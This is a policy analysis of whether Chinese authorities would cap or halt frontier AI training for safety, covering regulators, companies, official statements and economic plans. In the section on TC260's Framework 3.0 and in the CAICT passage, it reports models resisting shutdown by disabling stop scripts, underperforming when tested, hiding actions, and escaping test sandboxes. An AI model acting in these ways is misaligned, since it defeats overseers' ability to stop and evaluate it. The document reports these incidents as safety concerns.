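# Whether China's leadership would restrain frontier AI development for safety reasons

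## Who decides on AI in China, and what restraint could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to an index by the research group Epoch AI, American companies built every frontier model between 2023 and early 2026, and Chinese models followed an average of seven months behind. The Chinese Communist Party has the power to stop the companies that make China's models. Its leaders say that AI must stay under human control, but they also count on it for economic growth and national strength. Observers disagree on whether they would hold back China's best models for safety reasons. The answer matters outside China too, because a common argument against slowing AI development in the United States is that China would use the time to catch up.

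Restraint here means a deliberate state decision to delay, limit or stop the training, release, deployment or spread of AI models. It could range from a filter on chatbot answers to a ban on training, and different parts of the Chinese system would decide on different measures.

### The Party and the ministries

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Party's ranks higher. Xi Jinping leads the Party as general secretary. Below him are the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Politburo of about two dozen people, and the Central Committee of about two hundred full members, which meets roughly once a year in sessions called plenums. The State Council, a cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, runs the ministries. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to this bureaucracy written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Sheehan writes that real political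 power lies with the Party, which directs state bodies through reporting lines or through Party committees inside them. Ministries and agencies issue almost all AI regulations. Their superiors give direction and approval but seldom deal with the details.

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It has led on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and it runs the compulsory registration and testing of models. It also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The China Media Project (2025) instead places the CAC directly under the Party's propaganda department. Either way, the CAC is a Party body that developed as a regulator of online content. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under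 the CAC and writes technical standards for what developers should test, as well as non-binding guidance on AI risks.

After ChatGPT appeared, Sheehan writes, the leadership asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The role is not public, and it is hard to tell how well it works. The NDRC leads AI Plus, the State Council's programme to spread AI through the economy, and since mid-2023 it has also been the second-listed signatory on key regulations limiting AI.

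The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's regulations, and its research institutes do much of the technical work behind them. In April 2026 it led nine other agencies in issuing trial rules for the ethics review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Such joint documents are normal. For example, eight bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC and the commerce ministry, signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

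The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) once had more influence. It coordinated the 2017 national AI plan, when the CAC was marginal to AI policy (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Since a reorganisation in 2023, MOST has been the office of a Party commission on science and technology. It now advises the leadership on where AI is heading and funds large projects. Two other ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles export controls, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities.

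China has no close equivalent of the government institutes that test frontier models in Britain and the United States. Its nominal counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing universities and laboratories. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. Some of its members run such tests themselves.

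### The developers

Seven companies matter most for what follows:

- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, shook financial markets in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1 and released its V4 series in 2026.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, which developed TikTok, makes the Doubao models.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
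- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, is among the developers that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes as short of computing power.

Most of these companies publish at least some of their models as open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Once a company posts them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot take it back. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and withdraw a model if necessary.

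Chinese models now trail the American frontier by months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), from early December, puts Moonshot's newest model 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Kimi scores 46 or 47. On a different index, Kimi took 93 days to reach a level that a closed American model had already attained. Government testers have estimated somewhat longer lags for earlier models. Britain's AI Security Institute found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to closed frontier models released four to seven months before them, as NDTV reported, and its American counterpart put V4-Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives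 a performance gap of around 3 percent, which is hard to convert into time. Three to eight months is a reasonable range for the lag.

The range hides differences between fields. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested the offensive cyber skills of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's current model. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot then improved quickly. By October, K3.1 Pro had scored 95 percent on a different cyber test, up from K3's 58 percent (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

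The number of months by which Chinese models now lag American ones is also a poor guide to how fast China could advance alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that some Chinese capability is homegrown and some derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If American companies slowed down, China would get less capability from the United States.

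### The word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It can cover protection from accidents, crime, hostile states and threats to Party rule. Translators have to pick one of the two English words, and their choice often determines what foreign readers think the Chinese side has promised.

A pledge from December 2024 shows the difficulty. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments on what the English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. The China Media Project interpreted it differently, based on standards that the CAC released three months later and ten of the signatories had helped draft. Those standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core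 socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. In a set of sample questions linked to the standards, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power.

Both readings have some support. The CAC began with political content, but Sheehan writes that in the past two years it and the bodies under it have also taken up other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The Party's Third Plenum of July 2024 also used the phrase for "AI safety" in a passage on public safety, where content was not the concern. So an official who calls for *anquan* in AI may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, a chatbot that discusses Taiwan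 too freely, or both. The risks listed beside the word and the tests that developers have to pass are better evidence of what the official means than the word alone.

### A ladder of restraint

The measures open to Beijing run from mild to severe, roughly as follows.

1. Content filtering limits what a model may say. When the China Media Project asked chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, both named none and gave a stock reply about the government's work to preserve traditional culture.

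2. Pre-release testing makes a launch depend on passing an examination. Any model legally launched in China must first go through a filing with the CAC and meet its standards. A model that fails has to wait, whatever the reason for the failure.

3. Removing a dangerous capability means taking out one skill, or blocking it, while leaving the rest of the model alone. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence. It is unclear how deep the curbs go. Given K3.1 Pro's high cyber scores that month, they may restrict what users can ask for and leave the skill in place.

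4. Staged or closed release opens a model step by step, with safety reviews before anyone can download the weights, or keeps the weights private for good. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which a model needs one approval for its online service and another for its weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. DeepSeek may open the weights of a model whose assessed risk is below that of the strongest open one. Above that line it must meet extra conditions, and in the top tier it must document a margin of safety or keep the weights closed, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

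5. Export limits keep a technology from foreigners while domestic firms go on using it. China proposed controls on AI exports in October 2026; in Concordia AI's reading they do not spell the end of open weights.

6. A cap on training forbids models above a certain size or level of capability. No Chinese regulation is known to set one. The nearest thing is a pair of draft AI laws by Chinese scholars, which *AI Policy in China* describes: one comes from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the other from a group under the law professor Zhang Linghan. Both drafts flag special requirements for systems above a certain size and exempt some open-source AI. They are proposals by experts, and extra requirements for large models are a good deal weaker than a ban on them.

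7. A halt stops development altogether, for one company or for all of them, until the authorities allow it to resume. China has no known case of this in AI. It has done it elsewhere, for instance when it suspended approvals of new nuclear plants in 2011.

In the examples of removing a capability and of staged release, companies made the decisions themselves, so these are not yet restraint in the sense used here. But the state could make these existing practices compulsory.

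Capability restraint limits how powerful a model developers may build. A cap on training and a halt clearly qualify. Removing a dangerous capability qualifies in a narrow way, since a model that cannot attack computer networks may still be as powerful as its developers can make it in every other respect. Filtering, testing, staged release and export limits control what a model says, when it is released and who gets it, but still let a laboratory train the most powerful model it can. A test can restrain capability indirectly if it is so strict that no advanced model can pass, because companies will then have less reason to train one. But a release rule can also loosen without being rewritten. DeepSeek measures its models against the strongest open model of the day, so each stronger release by a competitor raises the level at which DeepSeek's extra conditions begin.

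The dispute about China is over capability restraint, and mostly over a cap or a halt. People often miss this when one side correctly cites the CAC's tests as proof that Beijing restrains AI and the other correctly replies that Chinese laboratories are training ever larger models.

The CAC can already tighten filtering and testing, and the commerce ministry can already restrict exports, but no ministry has an evident mandate to cap or halt model training. Such an order would conflict with AI Plus, which the State Council adopted and the NDRC runs, so it would almost certainly have to come from the Politburo Standing Committee, which in practice means from Xi.

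## The case that the leadership would act

One view holds that China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously and would restrain their own developers to avert it. The argument begins with the Party's interest in control, since a party that accepts no independent courts, newspapers or trade unions is unlikely to accept a machine that doesn't follow its orders. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, writes that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that the Party fears, among other things, that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's.

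The other premise is that a catastrophe would hurt China too. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a Party-run journal in February 2025 that existential risk from AI belongs on the national security agenda. Two months later, he told an audience at Alibaba that existential risk was "the more critical risk", ahead of military risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. He thinks China and the United States both want to keep advanced AI away from irresponsible actors, despite their differences.

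The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has gathered much of the official record in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The paper presents statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists as evidence that they want to coordinate on the risks of AI. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI has an obvious stake in the conclusion, and it mostly leaves out the passages on growth that surround the warnings it quotes. Its claim is also weaker than the view that the leadership would act, because a government can want a joint agreement and still refuse to slow down alone.

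China's leaders would restrain the country's developers only if they believed that Chinese models could cause a catastrophe and were willing to give up some capability to prevent one. Their public statements are fairly good evidence of what they believe, but there is much less evidence of what they would give up.

### What Party leaders have said

At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Central Committee adopted a decision with some 300 reform measures to complete by 2029. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* found four mentions of AI in the decision. The Committee listed AI among the strategic industries to promote. It promised better mechanisms for "developing and managing" generative AI, in a passage on cyberspace and public opinion, and proposed international cooperation on AI along with energy and taxation. It also pledged to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of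 artificial intelligence".

Concordia AI points out that the Committee put that last promise beside cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters, treating AI safety as a matter of national security and public safety. In these areas, officials plan for rare events that can kill many people. Sheehan called the sentence "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top of the Party, and thought that leaders intended to act on it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in *AI Policy in China*, also ranked it among the strongest public signals of concern at the top. A month after the plenum, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was more cautious and saw major open questions about what exactly worried China's leaders and what they meant to do about it.

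The Party explains such decisions to its officials in study guides. Publishing houses under its propaganda and personnel departments compiled one, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has partly translated as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. According to Concordia AI, an official guide stressed that safety must not be sacrificed for AI development and urged officials to strengthen "forward-looking prevention". This is about as firm as Party language on the subject gets. But the *100 Questions* also describes AI as helping to drive a new "liberation" of China's productive forces, and the guides do not specify what officials should do when the two aims conflict.

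That August, Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC director who would have to build much of the oversight system, told the state news agency Xinhua how China would carry out the plenum's decision. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he said China would develop standards to hold safety "bottom lines" while strengthening its own large models and computing power and guiding the use of AI in various sectors.

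At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, compared safety measures to the brakes on a car. He called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a large, visible danger that people ignore. Around the same time, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found references to AI safety in high-level plans for public safety and emergencies. This is modest evidence that the plenum's sentence had begun to influence the bureaucracy.

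On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told its members that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government had not used that phrase about AI before. Xi also called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems to provide "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Few high-level texts had been so specific about safety mechanisms; the plenum, for example, had promised oversight without describing it.

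It is harder to tell which risks Xi had in mind. The official summary does not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert on computer vision who had rarely spoken in public about large models. Xi also spent much of the speech on how China could win in AI, so a listener could have concluded both that AI was dangerous and that China needed more of it quickly. The measures he discussed included self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, more computing power, tax incentives, and government procurement.

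Xi became more explicit in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and how to keep decisions secure once algorithms take part in them. With AI advancing at "a staggering speed", he said, it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is "always under human control".

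Loss of control is a much narrower idea than the "safe, reliable and controllable" AI of earlier speeches, a phrase that could describe any well-made machine. Xi's use of the term is probably the best single piece of evidence that the leadership has absorbed researchers' concern about advanced AI. The setting weakens this evidence somewhat, because he was addressing foreign guests at an event where China was promoting its own model of global governance, and he was asking for an international framework. He also called AI a new engine of the world economy, and a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. CCTV's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) explained to domestic readers that running fast stands for development and running steadily for safety, and that China must neglect neither. Xi did not say which should take priority if the two conflict.

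In the 16 November 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article also says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, and adds that some may take the article as the journal's own view but that it does not call for a slowdown.

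The article's remedies are mild for a danger of that size. Eleven days later, the journal's website set them out in a shorter piece, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). It calls on governments to draw safety red lines, keep AI under human control, and leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because the great powers distrust each other, it proposes that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. 青原 also argues that no country can contain the risks alone. This is a good reason for an international agreement, but it is also a ready excuse not to restrain Chinese laboratories while American ones carry on.

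### Three versions of the safety framework

Leaders speak in general terms, and the standards committee TC260 fills in the detail. It has issued three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, each in September and under the CAC's guidance. The format has stayed much the same, so the versions show fairly well how official thinking about loss of control has changed.

In its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. The China Media Project noted that this scenario came at the very end of a long list of mostly familiar risks, such as crime, leaked state secrets, false information and discrimination. The general principles at the front of the framework did not mention loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded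 AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) describes version 1.0 as more like a "declaration" of goals.

Version 2.0 followed in 2025, after a year in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and small open models spread faster than expected. In it, TC260 described a scenario in which an AI system makes a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, then gathers resources, replicates itself and seeks power. TC260 also added a principle on "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website tied this principle to risks that threaten human survival.

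Version 2.0 also had more practical advice. Sheehan and Singer describe an appendix in which TC260 recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and a proposal for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. Developers were to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data. Excluding this material comes close to capability restraint in the narrow sense, because the model would never learn the relevant skills. The circuit breakers would give people a way to stop a model without making it less powerful.

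TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that a research academy and a data centre of the CAC helped to draft it, along with other institutes and companies. In the framework's preface, the committee writes that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress through autonomous learning and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It adds that whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control "demands attention and vigilance".

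In version 1.0, published in 2024, TC260 would not rule out that AI might one day escape, but in 3.0 it describes a trend that it thinks has already started. It also cites incidents from industry reports. Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the script meant to stop them. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In further cases, a model trying to improve its test score broke out of its isolated environment and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 concludes that these cases call into question whether people can interrupt such systems and whether safety tests can be trusted.

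TC260 has kept the principle on preventing loss of control but shifted its emphasis slightly. It now singles out AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control, then repeats almost word for word Xi's July formula of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Such agents are a more immediate and more manageable problem than an AI that seizes power. A regulator can address them with permissions, logs and off-switches, none of which requires a weaker model.

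In version 3.0, TC260 also calls for active study of shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risk. James Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, quoted a similar call from an earlier version and took it as recognition that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could evade its makers' control. They define a catastrophe partly by damage of at least billions of dollars, which they say fits the top tier of China's national plan for natural disasters. So China has an emergency system that could include AI, but TC260 was still calling for study of the guidelines in version 3.0.

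The call appears in a long opening sentence that also contains the phrase most quoted for the opposite case. TC260 wants equal weight for development and security, but it makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), an expression the Party has used for economic development for decades. In the next clause it calls preventing safety risks the "starting point and end point" of the work. Officials could therefore cite the same sentence to justify either delaying a model or releasing it. The next lines slightly favour release, since TC260 wants the state to take an inclusive attitude to AI research and give new technology room for error in controlled trials. However, it also wants the state to act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival.

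### What the texts commit anyone to do

The Framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The China Media Project described the first version as a roadmap, or even a wishlist. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, but say China is likely to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-made content, were in force within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The draft list also proposed standards on loss of control, so the subject has a route into regulation. But labelling, which reached regulation first, was an old concern of the CAC's and placed little burden on developers.

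Sheehan and Singer also judge that the Framework is meant mainly for domestic readers. TC260 launched version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that version 3.0 was also launched at cybersecurity week, at a ceremony in Jinan. This counts against the suspicion that the warnings are only for foreigners, although TC260 publishes an English translation with each version.

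Two other texts have more force. In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, which The Straits Times treats as a step from principles to more specific rules. The table lists both texts alongside the Party's statements.

| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do |
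|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Party and state bodies | Set up an oversight system for AI safety by 2029, with the design left open |
| Xi at the Politburo session, April 2025 | Party and state bodies | Speed up laws and rules; build monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with no published deadline |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, October 2025 | The state | Support AI research, data and computing power; improve risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight |
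| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers of agents | Get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | All countries | Guard against loss of control and agree on a global framework |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No one, as a matter of law | Follow voluntary advice on building, running and using AI |

Most of the obligations fall on the state. The guidelines on agents set some expectations for developers, but a company can meet them and still train a larger model. No text in the table sets a capability level at which training must stop, or names an official who would decide that a model had reached it.

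Some Chinese experts want to fill that gap. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who led the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft of an AI law, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, he cites warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and calls for strict criteria to prevent officials from abusing the power. He concedes that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

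In a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, about 40 experts led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University proposed similar measures on an international scale, including emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. The CAC organises the conference, so its officials almost certainly know about the proposal. However, the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, and not yet political leaders, were driving the discussion there.

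The missing legal power has limited importance because the Party can stop a company without a statute that mentions AI. Zhou's proposal would mainly make such an order more regular and predictable. The gap does show that nobody has had to settle in advance when the leadership would give the order. Any such order would probably be improvised in the middle of a crisis.

### How high loss of control ranks

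A government can acknowledge a danger without giving it high priority. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry MIIT, helps to write standards and test models. In a November 2025 report, it ranked AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT put grave harms that were already occurring first, gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, and gave "medium-low priority" to loss of control over a self-aware AGI.

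CAICT rated the severity of the danger very high, but ranked the risk lower because it thought such an event unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A ranking made on those grounds should rise as the technology advances. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in which Britain's AI Security Institute was examining it. After that incident and the ones TC260 collected a month later, CAICT would have trouble defending the same likelihood score today. Still, the ranking came seven months after Xi spoke of unprecedented risks, and it is the clearest sign of how specialists close to a ministry translated his words into priorities.

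Other observers describe China's view of loss of control in similar terms. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers who believe this would treat warnings about loss of control as a reason to build better controls, and as a reason to stop only if those controls failed. Sheehan and Singer take the official concern seriously, but they judged in 2025 that Beijing weighed the opportunities of development more heavily than the risks "in both rhetoric and practice". They thought Beijing hoped that technical standards and tests would let it avoid choosing between the two while it pressed ahead with AI Plus.

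A leader can take AI risk very seriously and still conclude that China needs stronger models of its own, because some of the dangers Chinese officials describe come from abroad. The Straits Times reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the infrastructure on which China depends. He proposed strengthening AI security in general. TC260's catalogue of risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software.

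Meanwhile, the companies are pursuing self-improving AI, which TC260 says demands vigilance. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Version 3.0 gives officials grounds to ask Z.ai how it would keep such a model under control, but they would need an instruction from higher up to make the company hold off until it had an answer.

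## The case that development comes first

Another view holds that the leadership would never order AI developers to hold back for safety reasons, because China needs stronger AI too much. People who take this view generally accept that Chinese leaders worry about AI, but expect them to choose growth and national strength whenever safety gets in the way.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the economist García Herrero (2026) argued in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that China had good reasons not to slow down. Its best models are catching up with American ones, and it is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. For China, a slowdown now would mean "accepting a ceiling just as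 its advantages become more clear".

García Herrero adds a commercial reason. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the American share of traffic fell from around 70 percent to nearer 30 percent in a year. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) for its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5. García Herrero concedes that traffic is not revenue, and that American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market. But if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have a chance to take the expensive end too.

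These are good reasons for Beijing to refuse a limit proposed by its main rival, as it did that month. They are less useful for predicting what it would do if a Chinese laboratory found that its own model was dangerous, because cheap electricity and a growing market share would not make that model safer to release.

Singer and colleagues studied the Chinese experts who warn about catastrophic risk, and in June 2025 they similarly judged that the leadership's immediate priority was AI innovation for economic growth. They were puzzled that the China AI Safety and Development Association included an industrial development centre under MIIT with little connection to AI. They suggested that it might be there to represent the development side and balance the members concerned with safety.

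Xi warned about loss of control in a July 2026 speech, after that judgement was made, but the speech has not settled the matter. DigiChina's *Forum* collected specialists' comments on it, and one contributor thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way AI safety researchers do. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended.

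### What the plans promise

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (July 2017) set the long-term goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. Its core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, with related industries reaching 10 trillion yuan in 2030.

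The State Council gave economic and strategic reasons. It said that China's growth was entering a "new normal" and that AI would supply fresh momentum. It also said that AI had become a focus of international competition, so China had to seize the initiative to protect its security. Safety was part of the plan from the start, but it was secondary to development. "While vigorously developing AI", officials were to minimise the risks and keep the technology "safe, reliable, and controllable". China was to have an initial ability to assess and control AI security by 2025, but the State Council set no numerical target for this.

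AI Plus followed in August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set targets of over 70 percent adoption by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030 for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents". The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, household appliances and wearables. These targets are the initiative's best-known figures, and they are easy to mistake for shares of the whole economy. The State Council did not define the base for the percentages, which could be people, companies or devices in use, so officials have some freedom to choose a flattering measure.

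Most of AI Plus is about using AI in fields such as science, industry, health care and government. But the State Council also promised to support better basic models and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. A short passage near the end covers safety, including monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), it is the first such plan since today's kind of AI became popular and the United States restricted chip exports. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced technologies. Many researchers noticed a new confidence. One recalled that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers still talked mostly about catching up.

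Under the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated into English by EUCLERA, the government will carry out AI Plus in full, expand its national computing hubs and study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters. It will also encourage work on AI agents and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". In a later chapter, the government promises a system for managing AI risks throughout a model's life. Among the plan's main indicators, the closest to a numerical AI target is the one for the core digital industries as a whole, which are to grow from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030.

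If Beijing capped the training of frontier models, some of these goals would suffer more than others. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how much each would suffer.

| Goal | Document | Measure | Damage from a cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 | 2017 plan | None | Severe |
| Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | 2017 plan | Size of the industry | Moderate |
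| Smart devices and agents above 90 percent by 2030 | AI Plus | Adoption rate, base undefined | Slight |
| Core digital industries at 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030 | Five-year plan | Value added | Slight |
| Pathways towards general AI | Five-year plan | None | Severe |

Factories, hospitals and phone makers could adopt a great deal of AI using existing models, so China could still meet most of its numerical targets under a cap on frontier training. The cap would do the most harm to goals that have no such targets. An official who opposed it would struggle to name a target that China would miss and would have to appeal to national ambition instead, which may well be the stronger argument in Beijing.

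### Who would lose if AI slowed

A Chinese plan becomes harder to reverse as it passes down through the government. Provinces submit their development plans to the national planners, who check that they fit the national plan. The provinces then guide the plans of their cities and counties. All regions and ministries report their progress to the Central Committee. Superiors assess local officials and decide their promotions, so each official has a reason to find something in the national plan that the locality can deliver.

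The formal pressure on officials to develop AI is weaker than this might suggest. The five-year plan has 20 main indicators, and the government classes only eight as binding, including carbon emissions, forest cover and grain capacity. It assigns responsibility for those eight to particular regions and departments. The digital economy target is "anticipatory", which means that officials should create favourable conditions for it. The plan's chapter on officials promises a more precise system for assessing their performance but doesn't mention AI, so on paper they wouldn't fail an assessment because a laboratory trained a smaller model.

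Informal pressure probably matters more. In the AI Plus document, the State Council told every region to produce "tangible results" and promised to publicise the best examples. MIIT wants to select 1,000 benchmark companies in manufacturing alone. A mayor whose city has one of these companies, or a large new data centre, can report a success and may come to oppose anything that would leave the building half empty. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) described similar enthusiasm within weeks of the first national plan, with flashy AI conferences in the leading cities and medium-sized technology companies eager to show off self-driving cars.

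Public investment also gives more people a financial interest in continued AI development. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. These figures cover every industry, and the share rose partly because Western and private Chinese investors withdrew. The money comes through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. In July 2026 Xi urged financiers to "invest early, invest small, invest for the long term and invest in hard technology", and fund managers who followed this advice now own shares in companies that a halt in development could ruin.

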